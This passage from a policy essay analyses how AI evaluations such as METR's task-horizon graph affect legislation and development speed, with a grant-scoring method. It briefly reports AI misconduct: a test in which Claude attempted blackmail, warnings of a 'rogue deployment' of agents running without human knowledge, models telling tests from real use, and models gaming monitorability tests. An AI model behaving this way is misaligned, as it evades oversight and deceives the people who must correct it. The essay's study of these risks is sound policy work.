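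The senators seem to have been more interested in the breach. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes it as the hearing's central example and reports debates about legal liability and competition with China. But one answer was based on a research finding. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people couldn't clearly interpret, and Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen this in an OpenAI model.

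The testimony could not have influenced the two House bills or the September letters, which all came earlier. It could still affect later drafts, and a requirement to disclose incidents during internal testing would be a plausible sign that it had. Such a requirement would address a gap in the Kill Switch Act, but the ten House members had already complained in their letter about voluntary reporting, so the change couldn't be credited entirely to METR.

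### Whether politicians respond only to events

Applying the three tests to each case gives the following picture.

| Evidence | Did a decision follow in time? | Did officials give it as a reason? | Would other evidence have sufficed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's submission on the task-horizon trend | Yes, in four months | No | Probably |
| US tests of Chinese models | No clear decision | Yes, in a senator's letter | Unclear |
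| Tests under the EU code | Hard to see from outside | Yes, the code requires testing | Not for testing in general, but usually for any one benchmark |
| Mythos Preview's hacking results | Yes, in about a month | Not in the announced terms | Not for the results, but probably for an extra test |
| METR's Senate testimony | Too late for the first bills | Not in those bills | Probably |
| The Hugging Face breach | Yes, in two days | Yes, repeatedly | Not for the timing, but perhaps for the content |

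The timing of the Kill Switch Act strongly supports the view that events prompt governments to act. In May 2026, after studying unreleased models at four companies, METR warned that agents working inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. This warning came two months before the breach and concerned a similar loss of control, but the Act appeared only after the breach. If its sponsors had picked a random day in the sixteen months after METR's Action Plan submission, the chance of that day falling within two days of OpenAI's disclosure would have been below 1%.

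Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, notes that the two parties now cooperate most often in response to crises. He cites the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. He also reports that current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned of existential risks the week before the September letters, so the letters can't be attributed to the breach alone.

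There is also evidence that politicians were ready to respond. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* covers a 2025 House hearing where a member asked about a test in which Claude had attempted blackmail. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes another member at the hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, who was already working on a bill to require that very capable AI be safe before release. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the draft behind the FRONTIER Act also came before the breach, so Congress had proposals to revive in September.

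It is less clear that measurements led to those proposals. The most direct link is the blackmail test, which Anthropic ran. Politicians could also have got their concerns from company executives, campaigners or their own use of chatbots. The evidence suggests that events largely determine when Congress acts and that earlier work affects what it proposes, but it doesn't show how much of that earlier work was measurement.

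Mythos Preview's test results did influence politicians, contrary to the claim that scores never do, though the case resembled an event in some ways. The model had found flaws in software that people use, and its developer had visibly changed its plans. Officials can act on a result like that more easily than on a rise in a benchmark average.

If measurements mainly prepare governments for incidents, their value depends on whether an incident happens while they are still current. Suppose the chance of that is 40%, and the chance that Congress would pass a good law after an incident is 20% without the measurement and 35% with it. The measurement then raises the overall chance of a good law by 0.40 × 0.15, or 6 percentage points. If it adds only one point when no incident happens, that contributes another 0.60 × 0.01, or 0.6 points, so about nine-tenths of its effect comes from cases where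 an incident happens. A funder who believes this should prefer measurements that would help officials in the weeks after an incident, such as a tested method for investigating what an AI agent did.

Relying on incidents has a serious drawback because companies choose which ones to disclose. Senator Andy Kim told the September hearing that many may never become public. If each disclosure leads to hearings and bills, companies also have a reason to disclose less. Independent measurement is one way to avoid depending on what companies disclose.

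### Distrust of evaluators

Officials may also ignore a result because they don't trust the people who produced it. Curi reports that critics have singled out evaluators, including some at METR, for their ties to the companies they would police and to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned about AI risk. One of the lead investigators of the breach is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

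*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the independence and the science of outside evaluation. METR takes no money from the leading AI companies and runs on donations, including about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. But companies give it free access to their models, and its policy is to disclose conflicts of interest it can't remove. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that employees of the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models.

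The damage from distrust depends on which way officials think the evaluator leans. In the earlier example, a regulator with a 0.20 prior leaves a model alone unless a test is positive, so the test's whole value of 4 comes from acting on positive results. Suppose the regulator suspects that the evaluator is alarmist and gives probability w that it would report danger whatever the test found. The value of the test to the regulator is then:

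value = 4 − 6w

If the regulator sees a one-in-three chance that the result can't be trusted, the test's value halves to 2, and at two in three the test is worth nothing. Accusing the tester of being too close to the companies does more harm when the regulator already plans to require safeguards, because the test's value then depends on the regulator acting on reassuring results. METR faces both accusations, so it could lose influence with cautious and sceptical officials for opposite reasons.

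A government testing centre might avoid some of this suspicion, but the American one has had problems too. In April 2026 the administration dropped a plan to have a former Anthropic researcher lead it. Chris Fall resigned as director after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to another outlet's report relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

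Closer ties to the White House could make a result more likely to reach someone with power, but they could also let political staff decide which results matter. An administration whose president has called fears about AI a "hoax" may not welcome alarming results. Some safety concerns already bypass the centre. Amazon took its worries about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A funder who expects a result to influence American policy therefore needs to know which official would receive it and whether that official trusts its source.

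## How a published measurement can speed up AI development

Besides officials, AI developers and their investors read published measurements, and their response may speed up development of the measured capability. A measurement has a steering effect if its existence or publication changes what AI developers build or how fast they build it. A funder can express a harmful steering effect as the number of days earlier that a capability arrives.

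Publishing a measurement might speed up AI development in three ways. Developers may train their models to do better on the measured tasks, investors may put more money into AI, and rival companies may compete over the published number.

### Turning each route into days

If developers trained heavily towards a benchmark, their models would improve faster on its public tasks than on similar private ones. The gain that carries over to the private tasks counts as acceleration, but the gap between the two doesn't, because a model that has only learned the test is no more capable elsewhere.

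Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is about 26 days of progress. Suppose a company trains towards a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and its score rises from 50% to 60% on the public tasks and from 50% to 54% on private ones. By the index's formula, the public gain equals 1.9 points, or 50 days of progress, and the private gain equals 0.8 points, or 20 days. The company has reached the ability at most 20 days early, and less if it would have trained on similar tasks anyway.

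A large effect on investment would show up in investors' memos that cite the measurement, and in computing budgets that grow by more than companies had planned before it came out. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to convert computing power into time. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the computing power available for experiments. Horizons and computing power have both grown exponentially, so the model implies, for some constant c:

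growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

If computing power grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. At OpenAI, both have doubled about every seven months. With a lasting 1% increase in computing power, AI would then reach each horizon about three days earlier, because computing power normally takes about three days to grow 1%.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms throughout and varies only in training compute. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive. The model also assumes that research labour isn't a bottleneck. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute gives reason to doubt this,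 so three days is only a rough figure.

If rivalry had a large effect, several companies would put their scores on the same measurement at the top of their release posts, bring launches forward to overtake one another, and move staff to the ability being measured. If a capability is a year away and rivalry makes progress towards it 5% faster, it arrives 17 days early. Some of that speed would come from delaying other abilities.

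| Hypothetical result of publication | How much earlier the capability arrives |
|---|---|
| Scores on private tasks rise from 50% to 54% | 20 days |
| Companies have 1% more computing power | 3 days |
| Computing power grows 1% faster for 11 doublings | 23 days |
| Rivalry makes a year's progress 5% faster | 17 days |

The 11 doublings lead from a one-hour horizon to a one-year horizon.

Visible scores can also make a race safer. In some models of technology races, developers who don't know where their rivals stand take more risks than those who do, unless a small lead is almost enough to win.

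### The case against the task-horizon graph

METR's task-horizon graph has attracted the most explicit criticism of this kind. In 2026 a critic who had built one of METR's own tasks argued that the graph had, on balance, probably increased existential risk. The argument has three premises:

- The most widely read uses of the graph didn't emphasise safety. They included a magazine article that used it as evidence against an AI bubble, and Sequoia Capital's *2026*, a January 2026 essay by a leading venture capital firm. Because venture capitalists tend to follow one another, the critic thought it likely that the graph had increased funding for AI.
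- Industry gains more from the information than the public does. Companies, investors and suppliers can profit from knowing the trend, while everyone else bears the risks. Ordinary people who use AI every day already have a good idea of what it can do, though their impressions may be six months old.
- The trend may fulfil itself, as Moore's law did. Moore's law began as an observation that chips were improving at a steady rate. Chip companies then invested enough to keep up with that rate because they expected to fall behind if they didn't.

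On this view the graph could do harm even if no company trained on METR's tasks or tried to raise its time horizon.

Thomas Kwa, an author of METR's original paper, has answered a similar worry, speaking for himself. He thinks AI companies already believed that AI could soon improve itself and were explicitly aiming for that, while the public was unaware of it, so the graph's main effect was to inform the public of what the companies already thought. Kwa accepts that the graph creates some hype. But if its main effect were extra investment, he would expect companies to ask METR how to make their models better agents, business customers to choose suppliers by time horizon, and roadmaps to include targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter.

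In the same discussion, an employee of a leading AI company made the narrower point that the company had its own reasons, unrelated to METR's benchmark, to care about long tasks and AI research. Most of the company's users choose a chatbot without knowing any benchmark results. This testimony is useful for understanding what developers work on, but much less so for understanding investors.

### How well the premises hold up

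The premise about readers is only partly right. In an essay, Sequoia Capital called the performance of agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". It extended METR's trend to predict agents that reliably do a day's expert work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. But the trend takes up only one paragraph of the essay, which relies more on Claude Code and other coding agents that had recently impressed the firm. Sequoia also had other sources of information, since it thanks staff at OpenAI and Anthropic for reviewing drafts. It used a doubling time of seven months even though METR's data on models released since 2023 showed a shorter one, which suggests that it wasn't following the measurements closely.

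Some widely read uses of METR's trend were warnings, such as the *AI 2027* forecast, which reached millions of people, including the US Vice President, according to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*. But audience size is a poor guide to effects on investment, since a few people who control large funds could matter more than millions of worried readers. *How to game the METR plot* cites anecdotes as grounds for suspecting that METR's graph influenced significant investment decisions, but disclaims any knowledge of boardroom discussions.

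The premise that developers benefit from the published measurement is weak, because they can test their own models before anyone else. OpenAI's goals support Kwa on this point. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes an October 2025 livestream in which the company said it aimed to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028. The Information notes that companies like OpenAI had pursued this idea for quite a while. Investors know less about unreleased models, so they probably learn more from the graph than developers do.

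The same livestream is also some evidence against Kwa. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described progress by how long people would need to do the tasks that models could do, and put the current level at about five hours. OpenAI was still reporting results by task length in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI may have chosen this kind of measure independently, and it set its public targets as kinds of researcher, not numbers of hours. But its use of task length is closer to the roadmaps Kwa described than one would expect if the graph had no influence on how companies think. Most roadmaps and contracts are also private, so the lack of public examples rules out only a very large effect.

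The comparison with Moore's law has a timing problem. METR published the graph in March 2025, after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it can't have caused any of the growth it first showed. If companies had then treated a seven-month doubling time as their target, progress should have stayed near that rate, but Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about four and a half months for 2025. Kwa also argues that Moore's law sped up the chip industry by letting companies plan for the next generation of chips, which is much harder with a time horizon.

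The comparison works better for computing power, because its growth depends directly on what investors believe. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this would delay a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and the same horizon at 80% reliability by seven years. If confidence in the trend persuaded investors to prevent the slowdown, the 50% milestone would arrive about four years sooner. If METR's graph accounted for 1% of that effect, it would bring the milestone forward by about 15 days.

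That 1% is a guess, and the critic's conclusion depends on such guesses. The evidence makes investment the most plausible route to harm, and it is consistent with a speedup of a few days or a few weeks. Anyone who calls the graph harmful overall would also have to show that the harm from this speedup outweighed the benefit of better-informed forecasters and officials.

### Christiano's case for publishing

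Paul Christiano made the best-known defence of publishing such measurements in 2023, before the graph existed, when he headed the research centre whose evaluations team later became METR. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he argued that sharing information about what AI systems can and can't do reduces risk even if it increases investment.

Christiano's main reason is that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company may spend too little on security, for example, or wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from real use. He also expected evidence of dangerous capabilities to affect policy more than it affected investment, since many people were already pushing AI forward as fast as they could. The people most responsible for that progress already knew fairly well what models could do, so published results would mostly inform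 outsiders. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could reduce risk by tens of percent.

Christiano also argued that acceleration costs less than it seems to, because faster progress now can mean slower progress later. If investors pay for an easy improvement today, it is no longer available to speed things up next year. Let k be the share of each day gained now that progress gives back later, and let w be the value of a later day relative to a day now. Then:

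net cost of one day's acceleration = 1 − k × w

For work on agents, Christiano guessed that k was 0.5. He thought a day would be about twice as valuable (w = 2) once AI was very powerful, because safety researchers could study more realistic systems and governments would be paying more attention. With those numbers, the net loss is zero. He was sympathetic to values of k from 0 to 0.9. With w = 2, that range gives results from a net loss of one day to a net gain of 0.8 days.

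A funder shouldn't reuse Christiano's value of 0.5 for k today. He chose it for agents when he thought companies might be neglecting them. He noted that k must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, and expected it to be negative in areas that already receive heavy investment. Agents are now one of those areas. If k is zero, each day of acceleration loses a full day. The days lost would also be closer to the period he considered most valuable.

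Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. That ratio should be lower now, because a main reason he gave for thinking the harm was small was the later slowdown. His argument about precautions doesn't depend on k, however, and the company and government cases give it some support. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview after seeing what it could do, and the White House reacted within about a month.

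One critic who replied when Christiano published the essay broadly agreed about sharing information but rejected his separate claim that agents built from language models are unusually safe. Christiano had in mind agents that break work into steps people can follow. The critic expected companies to train agents directly on the results of complicated tasks, which would make the agents harder to inspect. Developers have since relied heavily on such training. METR (2026) describes current models as extensively trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when an automatic check confirms success. This training removes much of the reason to think that faster progress on agents is harmless in itself.

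Another reply considered what would have happened without the measurement. Testing an agent that somebody was about to build anyway does little to speed up development, but designing a better agent for the test may give developers something new. Christiano doubted that such inventions usually speed things up much. Publishing an idea that others are about to find can save them only the time they would have taken to find it. For example, within two months of OpenAI releasing GPT-3, several people independently discovered that the model did better if it reasoned step by step.

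Open Philanthropy considered the same question in 2023, before it launched an earlier call for benchmarks. It told 47 senior people in AI safety it expected the work to shorten timelines, and asked them whether the call would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who answered, 11 were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. The survey is good evidence that the funder wasn't acting against the views of its field, but Open Philanthropy didn't ask how large the acceleration would be.

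Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but thought it would be bad if a grant paid for something like a $5 million training run. Nate Soares had no idea, partly because he saw no workable plan for what to do once tests revealed dangerous capabilities. His doubt was about decision value, since a warning nobody can act on doesn't justify speeding up AI development by even a few days.

### Evidence on the size of the effect

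In 2025, 11 major developers highlighted 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases, but 63% of those benchmarks appeared in only one developer's release posts. Companies can't compete directly on a benchmark that only one of them reports, so a typical new benchmark probably creates little rivalry, though the few that everyone reports could create much more. Release posts don't show whether a company trained towards a benchmark or chose it afterwards because its model had scored well.

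Comparing public and private tasks is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 0.8 doublings shorter without METR's public tasks, or about three months of progress at four months per doubling. This gap can't be read as three months of acceleration, because the model may be good at the AI research tasks that account for most of the gap, or it may have learned those particular tasks without becoming more capable elsewhere.

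*How to game the METR plot* points out that a company could raise its models' horizon without seeing METR's tasks, because METR has published a description of each one. Most of the tasks that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. Developers already train on such work for commercial reasons, so an improvement there can't be credited to METR. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the six tasks that take people two to four hours, most of which are cybersecurity contests. The author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on hacking for safety reasons, which would suggest that it wasn't trying to maximize its horizon.

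Benchmarks can also serve as training material. METR notes that developers can train on any task that a program can grade. A test that doesn't overestimate real-world ability therefore has to be more realistic than developers' own training tasks. Developers would want to buy such a test. They already pay suppliers such as Scale, Mercor and Surge for tasks, and The Information reports that Mercor's fast growth relies on the biggest AI companies. A few hundred free tasks probably add little to that supply if they cover ordinary software work, but they could add more if they cover a skill that no supplier has worked out how to grade.

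Keeping the tasks private doesn't remove every incentive to chase high scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated 40 months of a market with six AI companies, 51 groups of consumers, four kinds of funders, an evaluator, a regulator and the media. The companies couldn't see exactly what each benchmark rewarded, but they learned about it by comparing their scores with what they had expected. Funders gave more money to companies with high scores, which made chasing scores more worthwhile.

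In a simulation by Dave and colleagues, switching from public to private benchmarks brought scores closer to consumers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few. They built some of these patterns into the simulation and present its results as hypotheses to test. They measured how well scores matched consumers' needs, not how fast AI improved, so a funder can't use their results to estimate how many days a measurement would speed up AI development.

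The most direct way to test for this effect is to look for a change in the pace of progress after a benchmark appears. Ho and colleagues show that their method of combining benchmarks can detect rapid accelerations. On Epoch AI's index, the best reasoning models have improved steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The faster pace began six months before METR published its graph, and reasoning models are the obvious explanation.

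This comparison can rule out only a large effect. The 90% interval for a single model on the index is often three to five points wide, or about 75 to 130 days of progress, so the comparison would miss an acceleration of a week or two. A researcher could do better by comparing abilities. If models improved more on a newly measured ability than their general capability predicted, and didn't do so on similar abilities that nobody had begun to measure, the difference would estimate the steering effect. This would require private tasks and enough benchmarks to average out the noise.

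### Steering towards safety

A measurement can also lead developers to make AI safer. The critic of the task-horizon graph made an exception for tests of monitorability, meaning how easily people can detect what an AI system is doing and why. A company that wants a high score on such a test has to make its models easier to oversee. Coefficient Giving similarly hoped that published evaluations might start a race to make models more truthful.

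Whether a measurement is likely to steer companies toward an ability or away from it depends on whether they want that ability. A company gains little from a chatbot that helps people make biological weapons, and it may use a test of that ability to check that its safeguards work. A model that automates AI research would be very useful to a company, so a test of that ability is more likely to speed up its development. General tests of biology or chemistry fall in between, because the same skills are useful in medicine.

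Funders should be as sceptical about beneficial steering as about harmful steering. If companies mostly ignore outside benchmarks when they decide what to build, they will ignore many safety benchmarks too. Safety tests might still have a larger effect than tests of coding or research ability. Companies already spend heavily on those abilities, so another benchmark in those areas changes their plans very little. In an area they have neglected, a visible score could prompt the first serious effort, and the first improvements are usually the easiest.

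A safety score can rise without a real improvement in safety. A developer might train a model to give clear explanations during a monitorability test while it remains just as hard to oversee in ordinary use. As with capability benchmarks, the funder should count only the improvement that carries over to private tests and real work.

Both kinds of steering can be measured in days. Suppose a capability will become dangerous in 12 months and the safeguard against it will be ready in 13, which leaves people exposed for about 30 days. If a measurement brings the safeguard forward by 40 days and the capability by 5, the safeguard will be ready about 5 days before the capability becomes dangerous. If it brings both forward by 20 days, people will still be exposed for about 30 days, starting 20 days earlier.

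## How a grantmaker could score a proposal

No established method exists for scoring a proposed AI measurement. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI evaluation, lists the social value of one more hard benchmark question among unsolved problems. The procedure proposed here combines the quantities from the earlier sections.

GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, comes closest to having such a method. In 2025 it made 18 grants worth about $39 million to inform its own later funding, according to its *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact*. In *How does research affect philanthropy?*, Brown gives the example of a trial that costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of persuading GiveWell to move $10 million a year, for ten years, to a programme 11 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. Otherwise the money goes to programmes 10 times as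 cost-effective as cash. The improvement is small, but it applies to $100 million. After discounting, the trial scores 12 times cash, higher than either option. If the chance of a positive result were below about 25%, GiveWell would do better to spend the $2 million on programmes it already supports.

Real trials have led GiveWell to give more to one programme and less to another. It paid $4 million for a trial of small payments to Nigerian families who vaccinate their children. The effect on full vaccination was 1.7 times what GiveWell had estimated, and it later gave the programme more than $100 million. It also put $250,000 into a trial of a migration programme called No Lean Season. That trial roughly halved the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness, and Brown thinks GiveWell would have sent it about $5 million a year without the trial.

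GiveWell makes the decisions its research informs, so it can be fairly sure that somebody will use the results. An AI funder usually pays for evidence that officials and companies are free to ignore, and that developers may use to build more capable models. Its score therefore needs extra steps to account for both possibilities.

### The steps

1. Name the decisions that the result could change, and the person who owns each one.
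2. Write down what each owner would do after each possible result.
3. Ask forecasters how likely each result is.
4. Estimate how much outcomes would improve if the owners did what they said.
5. Multiply by the probability of use.
6. Subtract what the owners would have gained from other evidence anyway.
7. Subtract the harm from the steering effect.
8. Compare what is left with the cost of the grant.

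Steps 4 to 7 fit in one line. V(E and M) − V(E) is the counterfactual information from the measurement, P is the probability of use and S is the harm from steering:

score = P × [V(E and M) − V(E)] − S

An owner is a specific person with the authority to decide, such as the official who signs off on a testing agreement, rather than "the government". *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) points out that evaluation results feed into decisions that need clear-cut choices, so the funder should ask for clear-cut answers about what the owner plans to do now, what they would do after a high score and after a low one, and when they have to decide. An answer like "It would inform our thinking" counts as no change. If the owner would do the same thing after every result, the decision score can't be positive and the funder can stop. Asking these questions takes a few emails, so it suits a grantmaker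 that sometimes approves grants within two weeks.

For step 3, the funder should ask the applicant, a sceptic and the owner separately how likely each result is, before any of them sees the funder's opinion. Six researchers who estimated the value of nine of Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants first read a briefing that included the organiser's views, and he later thought it might have anchored them. If all three people give the same result a 97% probability, the test is worth funding only if the unlikely result would change something very important.

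Step 5 has a precedent in health economics. Heggie, Boyd and colleagues (2024) note in *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations* that traditional calculations assume everyone acts on new evidence fully and immediately, which is unlikely in health care. Sixteen of the 42 studies they reviewed use an approach that compares the value of better information with the value of better uptake. A health service can then see whether it would gain more from another trial or from getting doctors to act on existing trials. Some later versions use experts' estimates of how quickly uptake will grow.

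The last step has to include costs that come after the grant. A worked example in Good Ventures' *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* values one extra year of benefit from a $320,000 tuberculosis trial at $54 billion. Dividing the benefit by the cost of the trial gives a return of more than 160,000 to 1, which is far too high because it leaves out the cost of larger trials and the rollout. Similarly, the cost of an AI benchmark includes running new models on it and paying staff who can act on the scores.

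### The regulator's test, with publication

The regulator's test is worth 4 if it has no side effects. Suppose publishing it also helps developers, raising the probability of the dangerous capability from 0.20 to 0.22. If that probability is already rising by two percentage points a month, the increase is equivalent to 30 days of acceleration.

| | No test, danger 0.20 | Test used, danger 0.22 | Test ignored, danger 0.22 |
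|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of safeguards | 0 | 2.54 | 0 |
| Expected harm | 8 | 1.76 | 8.8 |
| Total | 8 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| Gain compared with no test | | 3.7 | −0.8 |

If the regulator always uses the result, the gain falls only from 4.0 to 3.7, because the safeguards catch most of the extra danger. If the regulator ignores it, the world gets the extra danger and nothing in return. With P for the probability of use:

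net gain = 3.7 × P − 0.8 × (1 − P) = 4.5 × P − 0.8

If the probability P that the regulator uses the result is one in ten, the net gain is 0.45 − 0.80, or −0.35. The net gain is zero when P is 0.8 / 4.5, or about 18%.

| Assumption changed | Net gain at 10% use | Break-even probability of use |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.35 | 18% |
| Publication raises the danger to 0.21, not 0.22 | 0.03 | 9% |
| Publication raises the danger to 0.24 | −1.10 | 32% |
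| The test makes no errors | −0.14 | 12% |
| A company will report an independent, equally good test anyway | −0.26 | 85% |
| The same, but the company hides half its positive results | −0.31 | 23% |
| Nobody outside the regulator's office learns of the test | 0.40 | 0% |

If the regulator uses the test only 10% of the time, even a test that makes no errors does net harm. Halving the acceleration makes the score slightly positive. Persuading the regulator to use the original test 30% of the time also makes the score positive, at 0.55. A funder in this position should pay to improve the regulator's ability to respond, or to limit what developers learn, before paying for greater accuracy.

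The break-even point changes most with whether another test exists. If the regulator will see an honest result from the company anyway, the new test adds little, and it justifies its side effects only if the regulator uses it at least 85% of the time. If the company hides half its positive results, that threshold drops to 23%. So the funder needs to estimate how honestly the company reports its results as well as how often the regulator would use the new test.

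If the unit is a billion dollars, a $5 million grant costs 0.005 and raises the break-even probability of use by only a tenth of a percentage point. But a funder with other good options will want to do better than break even. One that wants $100 of benefit for each dollar spent needs a net gain of 0.5, which requires a probability of use of at least 29%.

### Two proposals compared

The next two proposals are more realistic. The first is a public benchmark, with open tasks and a leaderboard, that tests whether AI agents can do AI research. The second is a private audit inside one company, much like METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. The company and a few officials see the audit's findings before the public gets a summary. All the numbers in the table are illustrative assumptions, in the regulator's units.

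| Assumption | Public agent benchmark | Private inside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Value if used, over all the decisions it informs | 2 to 12 | 1 to 4 |
| Share of that value that other evidence would supply | 50% to 80% | 10% to 50% |
| Probability of use | 5% to 20% | 5% to 35% |
| Acceleration | 1 to 20 days | 0 to 3 days |
| Resulting score | −0.5 to 1.2 | −0.1 to 1.3 |

The benchmark's value if used is higher because several companies and governments could apply it to many models. *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* similarly multiplies the value of a trial by the number of patients who could benefit. But the benchmark overlaps heavily with existing tests, and no particular official is waiting for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes important release decisions as relying "partially" on evaluations, and any one benchmark is only a small part of those evaluations.

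An audit can find things that no outside test would show. It is also less likely to happen without a grant, because METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, according to *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. But the company may refuse access, so the low end of the audit's probability of use is the same as the benchmark's. The audit's findings also apply to only one company at one time.

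The table converts days of acceleration into harm by reusing the regulator's example. If the danger rises by two points a month, each day of acceleration adds about 0.027 to the harm when nobody acts on the result. This figure slightly overstates the harm when somebody does act.

The lowest scores combine every pessimistic assumption and the highest combine every optimistic one, so both are unlikely. The ranges overlap too much to show which proposal is better, but they are more useful for finding what the answer depends on. With each input in the middle of its range, the benchmark scores about 0.03 and the audit about 0.31. The benchmark's score turns negative if it speeds up AI by 12 days instead of 10.5, or if the probability of use is 11% instead of 12.5%, and nobody can estimate either number that closely. The audit's score stays positive until the probability of use falls to about 2%.

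These scores leave out forecast value, which the funder could report beside the score, in bits, but shouldn't add to it. A funder that cares mainly about better forecasts might still choose the benchmark.

### Design choices that change the score

The benchmark's applicants could improve their proposal's score without changing what the benchmark measures. They could start by keeping the tasks private. If this halved the acceleration, the proposal's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.17. But outsiders couldn't then check the tasks for mistakes or judge whether they resemble real research. If that made officials trust the benchmark's results less, and the probability of use fell from 12.5% to 7%, the whole gain would disappear.

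A compromise is to publish some tasks for outsiders to inspect and hold back others like them. *Capability evaluations are not on track*, the full text of Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for proposals, asks benchmark builders to do this and to measure the difference between scores on the two sets.

Delaying publication gives officials time to put safeguards in place before attackers or rival companies learn the result. But if a benchmark stays informative for only 12 months, a six-month delay leaves outside forecasters just half that time to use it. The delay should therefore end on the date of the decision it protects, rather than after a standard period.

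An evaluator could weaken rivalry between developers by publishing the industry-wide trend without ranking anyone. METR did something similar in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and tried not to invite comparisons between them. But an industry average is little help to an official who has to decide about one company's model, and customers can't use it to reward the safer developer. For a safety test, where rivalry might help, the funder should usually want a leaderboard.

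The same pilot shows the drawbacks of sending results to decision-makers first. METR gave each company a private report and let the company decide which non-public information could be disclosed before writing the public version. In return, METR saw unreleased models, including their raw reasoning, and the companies had no right to approve the public report. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could have withdrawn silently. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its relationships with the companies.

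Silent withdrawal is probably the most damaging of these terms, because a company with alarming results has the most reason to leave. All four companies stayed to the end of this pilot, but readers of a future report wouldn't know whether another company had left, and would have to give less weight to reassuring findings. Announcing the participants at the start would fix this, though some companies might then refuse to join.

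Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to give evaluators access like an employee's and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so she argues that evaluators have no agreed standard to verify a company against, and that researchers can't develop one without seeing the evidence.

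In the regulator's example, if the regulator would use a published result half the time, publication scores 4.5 × 0.5 − 0.8, or 1.45. A secret result causes no acceleration, so it scores 4 × P, where P is the probability that the regulator uses it. Secrecy is therefore better only if P is above about 36%. Where Congress or the public has to push an official to act, secrecy could easily reduce P below that.

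### A trial run on 18 proposals

In the summer of 2026, the company FutureSearch tried out one part of such a score on real AI safety proposals and described the trial in *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*. AI agents searched funding sites for open proposals, and the company kept 18, which asked for between $50,000 and $2.9 million. For each proposal, its AI forecaster estimated the chance that, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a costly and publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work. It made separate estimates for a donation of nothing, part of the request and the full request. The 54 forecasts cost $57, or about $3 per proposal.

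FutureSearch turned the general question into a specific outcome for each organisation. These are six of them.

| Organisation | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Full request | Chance with no donation | Chance with full donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 members of parliaments outside the US sign its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| Palisade Research | Two US hearings or government publications cite new findings | $1.13 million | 40% | 59% |
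| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or government institutes document using its tools in official tests | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
| AI Futures Project | Officials use new materials in two government settings | $456,000 | 43% | 52% |
| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |
| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supports | $171,000 | 78% | 81% |

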